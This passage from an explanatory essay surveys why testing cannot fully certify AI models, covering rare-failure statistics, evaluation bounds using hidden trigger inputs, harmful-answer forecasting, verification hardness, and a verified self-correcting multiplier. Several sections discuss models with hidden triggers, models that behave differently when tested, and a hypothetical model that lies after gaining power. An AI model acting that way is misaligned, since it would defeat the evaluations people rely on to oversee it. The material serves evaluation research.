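The first two rows use 95% confidence. The third also requires an 80% chance that the test will detect the improvement if it is real. If the cars were only 5% better than people, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles. The human rate also changes over time (it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994), so a test that lasted centuries would end with an outdated comparison.

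Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, reported 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025. At the human rates of 2013, that distance would produce about 1.4 deaths and 98 reported injuries. Even a record with no deaths would only limit the death rate to about 2.4 per 100 million miles, more than twice the human figure. By 2026, driverless mileage could support fairly precise claims about injuries, but it was still far short of the billions of miles needed for precise claims about deaths. A fair comparison would also need data on human drivers in the same cities and conditions, since the national rates cover every kind of road.

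Kalra and Paddock recommend adding other evidence, such as simulations and pilot studies, and expect some uncertainty to remain when the public starts using the cars. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a system safety mailing list, objects that their calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. Developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the writer and colleagues calculated how much a record of safe driving adds to existing confidence in the car. Even with this method, they found strong claims hard to prove.

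Suppose an engineer thinks before testing that there is a 10% chance a system has a particular rare fault and a 90% chance it has none. After 10,000 random tests without a failure, Bayes' rule lowers the 10% only to 9.3%. After 393,000 it is about 0.6%, but an engineer who started at 50% would still be at 4.8%. The result therefore depends heavily on prior confidence, which is harder to justify for a learned model because nobody wrote its rules or can check them one by one.

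### Faults that are rare in testing and common in use

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the inputs met in use. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) works out how wrong a tester can be when the two differ. In one example, a car is rarely tested in snow, but its buyer lives where it snows on nearly every trip.

The proof compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically except on certain inputs, which Srivastava calls triggers. A random input is a trigger with probability e in testing and a larger probability d in deployment. Loss runs from 0 for a perfect answer to 1 for the worst, and L is the unsafe model's average loss on triggers minus its average loss on other inputs. If the unsafe model is always wrong on triggers and always right elsewhere, L is 1.

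The argument needs only these two models:

1. With probability (1 − e)ᵐ, m random tests include no trigger, and the tester sees the same results from either model.
2. In use, the average losses of the two models differ by dL. An estimate on the wrong side of the midpoint is therefore off by at least dL/2.
3. If a coin toss decided which model the tester got, and the results were the same for both, the estimate would be on the wrong side half the time.

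For at least one of the two models, the tester's average error is therefore at least

(dL/4)(1 − e)ᵐ,

however the tester arrives at the estimate. The bound could even be twice as large, because when the results are the same, the errors for the two models add up to at least dL, and so average at least dL/2.

The faulty multiplier and a flawless one fit these assumptions well if people use them only for a program whose first factor is always a whole number of mebibytes, counted in bytes. Then e is 1/131,072, while d and L are both 1. After 10,000 random tests, the bound is 0.23, so the tester's estimate of the error rate in use must be off by at least 23 percentage points on average for one of the two. A tester who reports an error rate of zero after a clean test is right about the flawless multiplier but off by 100 percentage points about the faulty one.

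A tester who chooses the inputs can do better. Trying powers of two as the first factor exposed this fault on the eighteenth query. To cover chosen tests, Srivastava therefore considers a fault with no such pattern. A random function scatters the triggers so that each new input is a trigger with probability e, whatever the tester has learned from earlier ones. The chance that m chosen tests hit a trigger is then at most me, and the bound on the average error becomes

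(eL/4)(1 − me).

This bound is much weaker than the first because its leading factor is e instead of d. Because the triggers are scattered, the tester can't aim at them, but they also can't be concentrated in the inputs people use. On average, users also meet triggers with probability e, so the two models differ by only about eL in use. With the multiplier's values of e and L and 10,000 chosen tests, the bound is less than two in a million. The argument also requires that people use far more inputs than the tester tries, because if they only ever used one input, a single query could be enough.

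The second bound therefore doesn't show that a large risk can escape a tester who chooses inputs well. That would require triggers that are common in use but impossible for the tester to find. Srivastava obtains such triggers only by assuming that certain computations are too hard for the tester, which is a different, computational limit.

Even the first bound describes a worst case. Srivastava acknowledges that typical trained models may not contain such faults, and the proof assumes that the unsafe model shows no sign of trouble outside its triggers. More generally, if a model can tell tests from use, the sampling assumption fails because its behaviour in tests is no longer a sample of its behaviour in use.

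### Forecasting from milder failures

Many faults show signs of trouble before they cause an outright failure. This gives some hope to testers of language models, which receive so many requests that even rare failures add up. A million flawless tests still allow a failure rate of three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day for a service answering a billion prompts daily. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) likewise expect failures that developers never saw in testing to become prominent in use.

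*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a chatbot's answers to the same prompt vary. A prompt that produces a refusal on one try may have a small chance p of producing a harmful answer on another. Testers can measure p for each prompt by sampling many answers or by calculating the probability of one particular answer. They can then see how quickly the highest values of p grow as they test more prompts.

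The method converts each p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is nearly linear in ψ when ψ is high. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose that the riskiest prompt in 100 has a 0.0006% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.25% chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −12 and −6, so testing ten times as many prompts halves the logarithm. If this continues, the logarithm is −3 for the riskiest prompt in 10,000, a chance of 5%, and −1.5 for the riskiest in 100,000, a chance of 22%. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably produce no harmful answers, but its results could still be used to forecast that a larger set would include a prompt with a high chance of producing one.

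Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the risk from the riskiest prompt among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Across all settings, though, the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. These errors were mostly on tiny probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

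Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation but leaves out other harmful answers. In a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers, the forecasts were still accurate. The largest set of prompts was at most about a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of prompts was impractical. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale, but their results can't confirm it.

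Such forecasts also assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two ways a forecast can fail even when they do. The trend may stop being linear beyond the tested range, or the test may miss a rare kind of prompt that is much riskier than the rest. Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on eleven models, using real prompts that a dataset marked as toxic and defining risk as the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word. The method underestimated the highest risk for every model. In one example, which they chose because the error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low on their scale.

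If common inputs carry no information about the rare ones, no forecasting method can help. The invented multiplier, for example, is completely right when the first factor ends in sixteen binary zeros and wrong when it ends in seventeen, so its correct answers give no sign of the failure. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose changing the model. They split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large set that simulates use, forecast the results on the large set from those on the small one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error on new inputs by a factor of about 60. The training makes failures easier to predict on the kinds of input it includes, but a model could still fail unpredictably on other kinds.

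### Making rare failures common enough to count

Testers can also use importance sampling, which means drawing inputs from a distribution that makes a rare failure more common and then correcting for the change. If input x has probability p(x) in the original distribution and q(x) in the new one, a failure on x counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. The weighted count of failures divided by the number of inputs drawn is an unbiased estimate of the original failure rate, as long as every failing input has some chance of being drawn.

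For the multiplier, a tester could pick the number of trailing binary zeros in the first factor uniformly from 0 to 63, then fill in its remaining bits at random. About three quarters of the tests would fail, and each failure would get a very small weight in the estimated failure rate. With 10,000 such tests, the estimate would usually be within 9% of the true rate of one in 131,072, while 10,000 ordinary random tests would probably find no failure. This method works only if the tester already suspects that trailing zeros matter.

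In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to find such inputs automatically. For small language models with one, two or four layers, they estimated how often random text would make a particular token the model's top choice. They picked tokens for which this happened between once in 100,000 and once in a billion inputs. They found the true rates by running each model on more than four billion inputs, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

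Two of the methods relied on importance sampling and used the model's gradients to identify input tokens that made the target more likely. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, split the model's internal activations from each ordinary input into two parts, then combined every first part with every second part, without searching for a failing input. This turns n real samples into n² artificial ones, so tens of thousands of runs can replace billions. The method is valid only if the two parts are independent.

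Importance sampling did best, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the known true rates, which a tester wouldn't have in practice. They did this partly because their measure of error doesn't work for estimates of zero. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) scored the unadjusted estimates with a measure that allows zeros. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while Quadratic Logit Decomposition tended to overestimate.

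Parulekar and Liu also tested a method that divides a rare event into more common steps. For the multiplier, a tester could estimate what fraction of first factors have at least one trailing zero, then what fraction of those have at least two, and so on up to seventeen. Each fraction is about one half, which takes few samples to measure, and the product of all seventeen is one in 131,072. For language models, the steps are internal states that bring the target token closer to being the top choice. The new method's estimates were less biased but more scattered. It generally did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, and worse when underestimates counted much more, as they might for a dangerous failure.

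These experiments used tiny models, single-token outputs and artificial text whose probabilities the researchers knew exactly. Searching for examples also can't work for every rare event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Finding an input with a particular hash is practically impossible, but treating the outputs as random gives an estimate of that hash's probability. A general method for estimating probabilities without finding examples would have to use the model's internal workings. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for wide networks with random weights, but trained networks have structure that random ones lack.

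Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to the answers of ordinary chatbots. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one harmful answer.

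To measure the risk of rare harmful answers with fewer samples, researchers altered a model's internal activations so that it gave harmful answers more often, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Another model decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged even one harmless answer in 10,000, its mistakes could account for much of a risk that small. Agreement between the two sampling methods would not reveal this, because both used the same model to judge answers.

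Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording can be badly wrong for another.

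## Why no general procedure can check every case

A worst-case guarantee for a chatbot would have to cover every wording of a request, including those nobody has tested. Mathematicians have proved several limits on such guarantees, and each depends on what the tester can see and may assume about the model.

### When the tester sees only answers

A black-box tester can run the model on any input but knows nothing about how it works, so the tester has to try every input to guarantee that the model is always right.

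Suppose the tester stops with one input, z, untried, and the model has answered all the others correctly. A model that is right everywhere would have given these same answers, and so would one that is wrong only on z. The tester can't tell the two apart, so it must reach the same verdict on both, and that verdict is wrong for one of them.

Choosing each input based on earlier answers doesn't help, because a run of correct answers doesn't reveal which untested input will fail. Choosing inputs at random helps little. If the model fails on only one input, and that input is randomly chosen, a tester who tries half of all inputs has a 50% chance of finding it and would need to try 95% of them to have a 95% chance.

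The invented multiplier takes two 64-bit numbers, so it has 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible input pairs. A billion computers, each testing a billion pairs per second, would take about 11 trillion years to test them all.

A multiplier for 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 input pairs, and a computer could test them all quickly. If the multiplier always gives the same answer to the same input, passing every test proves it correct. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra was therefore too pessimistic about cases like this when he wrote in 1972 that testing can show "the presence of bugs, but never their absence". Zhu, Hall and May quote his line at the start of their survey, *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*.

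Prior knowledge can also reduce the number of tests. Suppose the tester knew that the 64-bit multiplier either makes no mistakes or fails exactly when its first factor is divisible by one unknown power of two, from 2 to 2⁶³. Testing 0 × 1 would then be enough, because zero is divisible by all of these powers and a right answer would rule out every possible fault. Without such knowledge, the faults could follow any pattern, and the tester would need all 2¹²⁸ tests.

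### When inputs can be any length

A program that sorts lists has no largest input, since someone can always add another item to the list. Nobody can try every input, even in principle, but a tester who can read the program's code might use it to choose a finite set of tests that is enough to check the program.

In *Toward a theory of test data selection* (1975), Goodenough and Gerhart gave conditions under which passing tests proves a program correct. They considered rules for choosing tests, such as running every line of the program at least once. As Zhu and colleagues explain, such a rule is reliable if the program passes either all the test sets it allows or none of them. It is valid if, for every error in the program, it allows some test set that reveals the error. If a rule is both reliable and valid, a program that passes one allowed test set must be correct. By validity, an error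 would make the program fail some allowed test set, and by reliability the program would then fail all of them, which contradicts its having passed one.

It is hard to show that a rule meets these conditions. Goodenough and Gerhart gave examples in which running every line, or even every path through the code, can miss an error. A simple case is a program that should double a number but squares it. It has only one path, and a tester who tries 2 gets the right answer, 4. Running every line is an even weaker test of a typical neural network, because the network carries out almost the same additions and multiplications on every input.

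Howden (1976) proved in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* that no procedure can produce a reliable test set for every program. A test set is reliable if it reveals an error whenever the program has one.

Every program has a reliable test set with at most one test. If the program is wrong, any single input on which it fails is enough. If the program is right, there is no error to reveal, so even an empty test set is reliable. But a tester who doesn't know whether the program is right can't tell which case applies.

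One way to prove that no procedure can always find a reliable set uses the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for every program. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take any program Q that needs no input. Write a program P that receives a whole number n, runs Q for n steps, and outputs 1 if Q has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't.
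2. Let the specification be that P should always output 0. P is then correct exactly if Q never stops.
3. Suppose that a procedure could read P and produce a reliable finite test set. Run P on those tests. If every output is 0, Q never stops. If any output is 1, Q does stop.
4. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem for every Q, which is impossible.

If Q stops after three million steps, for example, P passes every test below three million and fails every test from there on.

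Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this limit to almost anything people might want to know about a program's behaviour. No procedure can determine for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on what a program does rather than how it is written, and some programs have it while others don't. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever print a certain password. A program that silently runs any program Q and then prints the password will print it if and only if Q stops, so a procedure that could always answer the password question would again solve the halting problem.

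Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to most learned models in use. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) applies the theorem to AI systems but notes that it doesn't cover language models with finite numerical precision and a fixed context window (a limit on how much text they can process at once). With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different prompts of 1,000 tokens, a finite number but far too many for anyone to try. An agent that can save notes to files and read them later comes closer to the unbounded case, because its memory can keep growing.

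### When the tester knows the alternatives

Howden also identified classes of programs and errors for which testing every path is reliable. More generally, a tester can do better by narrowing down what the program might be. *Testing by Means of Inductive Program Learning*, by Bergadano and Gunetti, explains two standards for a test set that Budd and Angluin distinguished in 1982. The first, which is Howden's, requires that if the tested program agrees with the correct program on every test, it agrees with it everywhere. The second requires the tests to distinguish the tested program from every different program on a stated list. If the list includes a correct program, a test set that meets the second standard also meets the first, so passing it proves the tested program correct.

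*Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) proves that a finite test can establish that two programs are equivalent if both belong to a known finite collection. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the collection's size, which is about 20 for a million programs. But some collections need many more. If a collection contains the correct multiplier and 2¹²⁸ others, each wrong on a different input pair, the tester again has to try every pair.

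Bergadano and Gunetti built software that chooses tests in this way. It finds a program on the list that fits all the results so far, looks for an input on which that program and the tested one differ, and adds the input to the test set. It repeats this until no program on the list both fits the results and differs from the tested one. But no general procedure can determine whether two programs are equivalent, so the software stops looking for a difference after a limited time.

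For a neural network, the obvious list contains every possible setting of its weights. A network with a million 16-bit weights has 2^16,000,000 settings, so even the base-2 logarithm of the list's length is 16 million. The list may also contain no correct program, since perhaps no setting of the weights makes the network multiply perfectly.

### When the tester can read the weights

A white-box tester may be able to use a model's weights to prove something about inputs that nobody has run. Many neural networks are made of simple nodes, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and applies a function called ReLU. This function replaces negative numbers with zero:

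ReLU(x) = max(0, x).

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) considers whether, given linear conditions on the inputs and outputs of such networks, any input that meets the input conditions produces an output that meets the output conditions. If the output conditions describe a fault, proving that no such input exists gives a worst-case guarantee. In an aircraft collision-avoidance network, for example, the input conditions might describe another aircraft directly ahead, and the output conditions the advice "clear of conflict".

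Katz and colleagues stated that this problem is NP-complete. This means that if a suitable input exists, there is evidence of it that a computer can check quickly. But a fast method for answering the question in every case would also give fast methods for a wide range of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Sälzer and Lange (2022) found flaws in the original proof and repaired them in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*.

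The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, such as

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

The task is to make each letter true or false so that every clause is true. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. A network can then represent the puzzle with these formulas:

- "not x" is 1 − x.
- "x or y or z" is 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z), which is 0 if all three are 0 and exactly 1 if at least one of them is 1.
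- The output is the sum of the clauses, which equals the number of clauses only if all of them are true.

In the example, setting B and C to 1 and the other letters to 0 gives an output of 3, so the puzzle has a solution. A method that could always tell whether a network's output can reach a given value would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind.

But a network also accepts fractions. If every letter is ½, every "not" is also ½, and the three parts of each clause add up to 1½. The "or" formula turns this into 1, so every puzzle appears to have a solution. Katz and colleagues added nodes to exclude fractions, but Sälzer and Lange showed that these nodes accept every value between 0 and 1. They replaced them with

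ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this to be zero for every letter repairs the proof.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof that a computer can check the evidence quickly. Katz and colleagues used the suitable input as evidence, without showing that a computer could write it down in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used a list of which ReLU nodes are on and which output zero. Once a tester has this list, only linear equations and inequalities remain, and computers can solve these efficiently. A tester can try every list if the network has only a few ReLU nodes, but n nodes can have up to 2ⁿ lists, so this soon becomes impractical as n grows.

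The problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. It is also NP-hard for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number.

All this hardness depends on P differing from NP, which nobody had proved as of early December 2026. P contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP contains those for which it can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. If the two were the same, a tester could in principle answer Katz and colleagues' question in polynomial time, though perhaps still too slowly to be useful. A black-box tester who knows nothing about the model would still have to try every input, because the need to do so doesn't depend on computing power.

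Under standard cryptographic assumptions, which are stronger than P ≠ NP, there are models whose faults no efficient tester can find by running queries.

### A program that contradicts its checker

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, proved a different kind of limit, which applies when the checker is itself an AI system. Their system reads a program and answers that it always stops, that it doesn't always stop, or "don't know". They define three properties:

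- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer. It may answer "don't know" as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts the system if they assume that it is accurate. They may base this on proofs or test results, and they may be mistaken.
- The system is human-level if it has some chance of solving every case for which a person has a provably correct solution.

No system can be accurate, safe to trust, and human-level all at once. A system that always answers "don't know" is accurate and safe to trust, but it is not human-level.

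The simplest version of the proof assumes that the system, A, always finishes and gives the same answer each time. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that does the following:

- Ask A whether G always stops.
- If A answers that it does, loop forever.
- Otherwise, stop.

A program can include a reference to its own text, so G is an ordinary program. The proof has four steps:

1. If A answers that G always stops, G loops forever, and the answer is wrong.
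2. An accurate A therefore never gives this answer about G.
3. Since A doesn't give this answer, G stops.
4. People who trust A assume that it is accurate, so they can use steps 1 to 3 to prove that G stops. A can't give the right answer, so it isn't human-level.

A can't answer that G fails to stop either, because that would also be wrong. It has to answer "don't know".

The full proof also covers systems that answer partly at random or don't always finish. In that version, the program receives a supposed record of A's calculation instead of running A itself. It checks that every step is genuine and uses the record to construct the contradiction.

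Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result in several directions. One concerns whether a program ever enters a state that someone has defined as harmful. Another adds a time limit. For any limit T, there is a program with a short proof that it won't stop within T steps, but an accurate system can't give this answer without working for almost T steps itself. The problem remains when the system gives probabilities that only have to be within 0.25 of the true ones. If such a system always finishes, it must always abstain on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

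If developers trained a new version of A to recognise G, someone could write another program that queries that version about the program itself, and the same proof would apply.

People have only a narrow advantage over A in this proof. Their proof that G stops assumes that A is accurate, and G could loop forever if it isn't. Another computer that made the same assumption could also prove that G stops. Someone could also write a program that asks a person instead of A. A person who never makes false claims couldn't say that this program stops, although a bystander who trusted that person could. Panigrahy and Sharan don't claim that human reasoning is superior in general, and they distinguish their theorem from older arguments by the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose that people have mathematical insights no machine can have.

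Panigrahy and Sharan also acknowledge that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting cases. The invented multiplier doesn't consult its tester, so this theorem doesn't rule out checking it. More speculatively, they suggest that programs might one day make such calls to general-purpose AI systems. An agent could do this if it had access to the system responsible for approving it.

### One model at a time

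These theorems show that no single method works for every program or network in some large class, but they don't rule out checking a particular model. Each method fails on some cases, but another method may handle them. Despite Rice's theorem, for example, researchers proved that the 23 small components described earlier are correct at every size.

Katz and colleagues also showed that an NP-complete problem can be manageable in practice. Their verifier, Reluplex, first solves the linear part of the problem, ignoring violations of the ReLU rule, and then repairs the violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one with a particular node on and one with it off, only when repairs aren't enough.

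Reluplex, a program for proving properties of neural networks, was tested on 45 networks from an early prototype of a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLU nodes, which allowed up to 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Reluplex could ignore most of these. In about eight hours, it proved that 42 networks would never advise "clear of conflict" in one kind of situation with another aircraft directly ahead. Another property took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks, and Reluplex ran out of time on the other four. It also found an input for which one network's advice differed from the table it was meant to reproduce.

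These proofs cover every sensor reading within the stated ranges, including infinitely many that nobody tested. But Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle have affected the results. Katz and colleagues proposed repeating the calculations with exact arithmetic in future work.

Earlier dedicated tools had handled only 10 to 20 hidden nodes in a single layer. Handling 300 nodes was a big advance in 2017, but it doesn't indicate the limit for verifiers in 2026. Verification is also limited because the tester has to state the property as linear conditions, which is easy for "never advise 'clear of conflict' here" but not for "tell the truth".

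If the invented multiplier were a ReLU network, a tester could connect two copies of it, give them the same factors in opposite orders, and use a verifier to check whether their answers can differ. A verifier that finished would find the fault even if nobody suspected that trailing zeros mattered. Finding no difference wouldn't prove the multiplier correct, since a model that always outputs zero gives the same answer in both orders. Katz and colleagues used two linked copies to check that small changes in any input cause only small changes in the output, but they succeeded only with small networks.

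A verifier can also get around the hardness by leaving some cases undecided. Agarwal argues that a procedure can be any two of sound (never approving a bad model), complete (approving every good one) and fast, but not all three. Reluplex is designed to be sound and complete but can be very slow. Other verifiers work faster by calculating a range that must contain each node's value. If the ranges rule out the fault, the model is safe from it. If they don't, the model may be faulty or the ranges may be too wide.

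Agarwal's argument from NP-completeness depends on P differing from NP. A second argument, meant to hold whether or not P equals NP, is less convincing. It relies on the limited number of queries a fast procedure can make. In Agarwal's example, a model outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold and 0 otherwise, and it counts as aligned (behaving as intended) if the threshold is at most 0.05. Models with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only for inputs between those two numbers, so a tester who makes no queries there can't tell them apart.

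But the threshold is the model's only weight, and a white-box tester can read it. Even a black-box tester can tell these two models apart by querying 0.05, where one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. The argument therefore applies to testers who rely on queries and don't know where to look, but not to every fast procedure.

### Whether safety tests give only an illusion

In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), an opinion piece for Scientific American, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues for the much broader conclusion that safety testing can at best create an illusion that language models are safe. He refers to a proof in the journal *AI & Society*.

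The article compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then lie to achieve its goals. Both rules fit all the data from before that date, so Arvan concludes that no research could have revealed which one the model had learned until it was too late.

For a black-box tester, this is the argument about the untried input z, and it correctly concludes that passing a test can't rule out every later failure. The problem is worse if a model recognises tests and behaves differently in them. But a tester can investigate Arvan's two rules in advance. A language model learns the date from its input, so a tester can give it a later date and a story in which it has gained power. The model might recognise that the story is false, so honest answers wouldn't show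 which rule it follows, but a lie would show that it follows the dangerous one.

The two models would also differ in their weights, because something in the dangerous one has to respond to the trigger. Arvan replies that research into a model's inner workings also covers only a tiny fraction of possible situations. This is a fair objection to studies that examine a model on a sample of inputs. But Katz and colleagues used the weights to prove results for every input in a stated range. Nobody knows how to do this for honesty in a large language model, but Arvan's two rules don't show that it is impossible.

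The number of functions a language model could learn, which Arvan also emphasises is practically infinite, is a poor guide to how hard the model is to check. An 8-bit multiplier with an 8-bit output could compute any of 2^524,288 functions, yet 65,536 tests, one for each pair of inputs, are enough to establish that it computes the right one. A language model is much harder to check because it has so many possible inputs and people can't define the right answer for all of them.

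Two rules also aren't equally likely just because both fit the data. A bridge that has stood for ten years fits the rule "carry traffic safely" and also the rule "carry traffic safely until next New Year's Day, then collapse". Engineers dismiss the second rule because they understand steel and concrete. Researchers know much less about which rules training tends to produce, so they have less reason to dismiss Arvan's dangerous rule. They can't estimate how likely it is by counting possible rules; they would need evidence about training.

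Arvan proposes controlling AI systems as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But the same argument applies to people, because a lifetime of obeying the law also fits the rule "obey until I can get away with it". If societies can still rely on incentives, limited evidence about behaviour must be good enough for some purposes. Passing a safety test does give an illusion of safety if a developer presents it as a guarantee for every situation. A bound on the failure rate for a stated distribution of inputs is a much weaker claim, and Arvan's argument doesn't refute it.

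## When a small test can certify a lot

For some tasks, a bound on the average failure rate is enough to guarantee a right answer on every input. The impossibility results for arbitrary functions rely on faults that could be anywhere and are unrelated to the answers a tester has already seen. In arithmetic, a tester can use the relations between answers to find errors or even correct them. When a task lacks such structure, a tester may still get help from the model's owner, from two rivals, or from the model itself.

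### False identities fail almost everywhere

Suppose someone claims that two long algebraic formulas are always equal. Each is a product of 100 two-term brackets, so expanding it could produce 2¹⁰⁰ terms. A tester can instead pick a random whole number from 0 to 10¹² − 1 for each variable and evaluate both formulas. The claim is false if the results differ and almost certainly true if they agree.

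The reason is the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, from the late 1970s. Let F be a polynomial of degree d that isn't zero everywhere, and pick the value of each variable at random from a set of N numbers. Then

P(F(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0) ≤ d / N.

Here F is the difference between the two formulas, and d is at most 100. A false claim therefore passes one test with probability at most one in ten billion.

With a single variable, the lemma holds because a polynomial of degree d has at most d roots. The proof for more variables builds on this:

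1. Write F in powers of x₁. Let k be the highest power, and let Q be the polynomial in the other variables that multiplies it. Q has degree at most d − k and isn't zero everywhere.
2. Pick the other variables first. By the lemma for fewer variables, Q comes out as zero with probability at most (d − k) / N.
3. If Q isn't zero, what remains is a polynomial of degree k in x₁ alone. It has at most k roots, so x₁ hits one with probability at most k / N.
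4. The two probabilities add up to at most d / N.

Unlike an arbitrary function, a low-degree polynomial can't be wrong on one input and right on all others. The lemma works as a test for formulas because a limit on the degree can be read from the formula. It doesn't apply directly to a neural network, whose output need not be a low-degree polynomial of its input. It also fails in the invented multiplier's arithmetic modulo 2⁶⁴, where two nonzero numbers can multiply to zero. For example, 2⁶³ · x has degree 1, yet it is zero for every even x.

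### Repairing the multiplier

The multiplier can be repaired by other means. It errs when its first factor is a multiple of 131,072, so a user could avoid the fault by never passing it such a number. But this requires knowing about the fault. The following identity works without that knowledge:

ab = (a + r)(b + s) − r(b + s) − (a + r)s + rs.

To multiply a by b, the user picks r and s at random from the 64-bit numbers, asks the model for the four products on the right, and combines them by ordinary addition and subtraction modulo 2⁶⁴. With small numbers in place of random ones, say r = 5 and s = 10, the calculation for 131,072 × 3 is

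131,077 × 13 − 5 × 13 − 131,077 × 10 + 5 × 10 = 1,704,001 − 65 − 1,310,770 + 50 = 393,216,

which is right, although the model gets 131,072 × 3 itself wrong.

Adding a random number to a, modulo 2⁶⁴, gives a result equally likely to be any 64-bit number, whatever a was. Each of the four calls, taken alone, therefore gives the model a uniformly random pair, on which it errs with probability 1/131,072. All four answers are right with probability at least 1 − 4/131,072, or about 99.997%. This holds for every a and b, including those sent by a program that counts memory in mebibytes, because the randomness comes from the user's choice of r and s.

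(For this particular fault the chance of an error is even lower. If a is a multiple of 131,072, then a + r is a multiple exactly when r is, so the four calls are either all right or all wrong.)

The user doesn't need to know the exact error rate either. Suppose the multiplier has passed 21,000 random tests. A model with an error rate above 0.1% would do that less than once in a billion times, so take 0.1% as the limit. Four calls then give a wrong product with probability at most 0.4%. If the user repeats the procedure nine times with new random numbers and takes the majority answer, at least five of the nine must be wrong to spoil it, which has a probability of at most

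126 × 0.004⁵ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰,

or less than one in seven billion. Showing such a low error rate by direct testing would take about 23 billion random tests without a failure, and the result would apply only to random pairs. The price of the repair is 36 calls for each product. It also requires that the model behave in use as it did in the tests, and that the user's additions and random numbers be sound.

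Nobody needs this for 64-bit numbers, which every processor multiplies exactly, but real learned multipliers have had faults of the same kind. *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* (2016) describes networks that got more than 99% of random 100-digit products right but failed much more often on very symmetric numbers and on numbers that required long carries. One network failed on 38 of the 100 pairs of single digits when the digits had many leading zeros, so a network could be right on 2 × 2 and wrong on 000…002 × 000…002. If such a network errs on 1% of uniformly random pairs, four calls to it would give the last 100 digits of any product with a probability of at least 96%, and a majority vote would raise that probability further.

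A function is random self-reducible if someone can compute its value at any input from its values at random inputs. According to *Systematic Use of Random Self-Reducibility against Physical Attacks* (2024), Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved that every such function has a self-corrector. A self-corrector turns a program that is right on most inputs into one that is right on every input with high probability.

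Self-correctability also sets a limit on learned models. *Some Applications of Coding Theory in Computational Complexity* notes that if no fast program can compute a self-correctable function on every input, then no fast program can compute it on nearly every input either, since the corrector would turn a program that is nearly always right into one that is always right. For a hard problem of this sort, a learned model that is nearly always right may not exist.

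### Testing without an answer key

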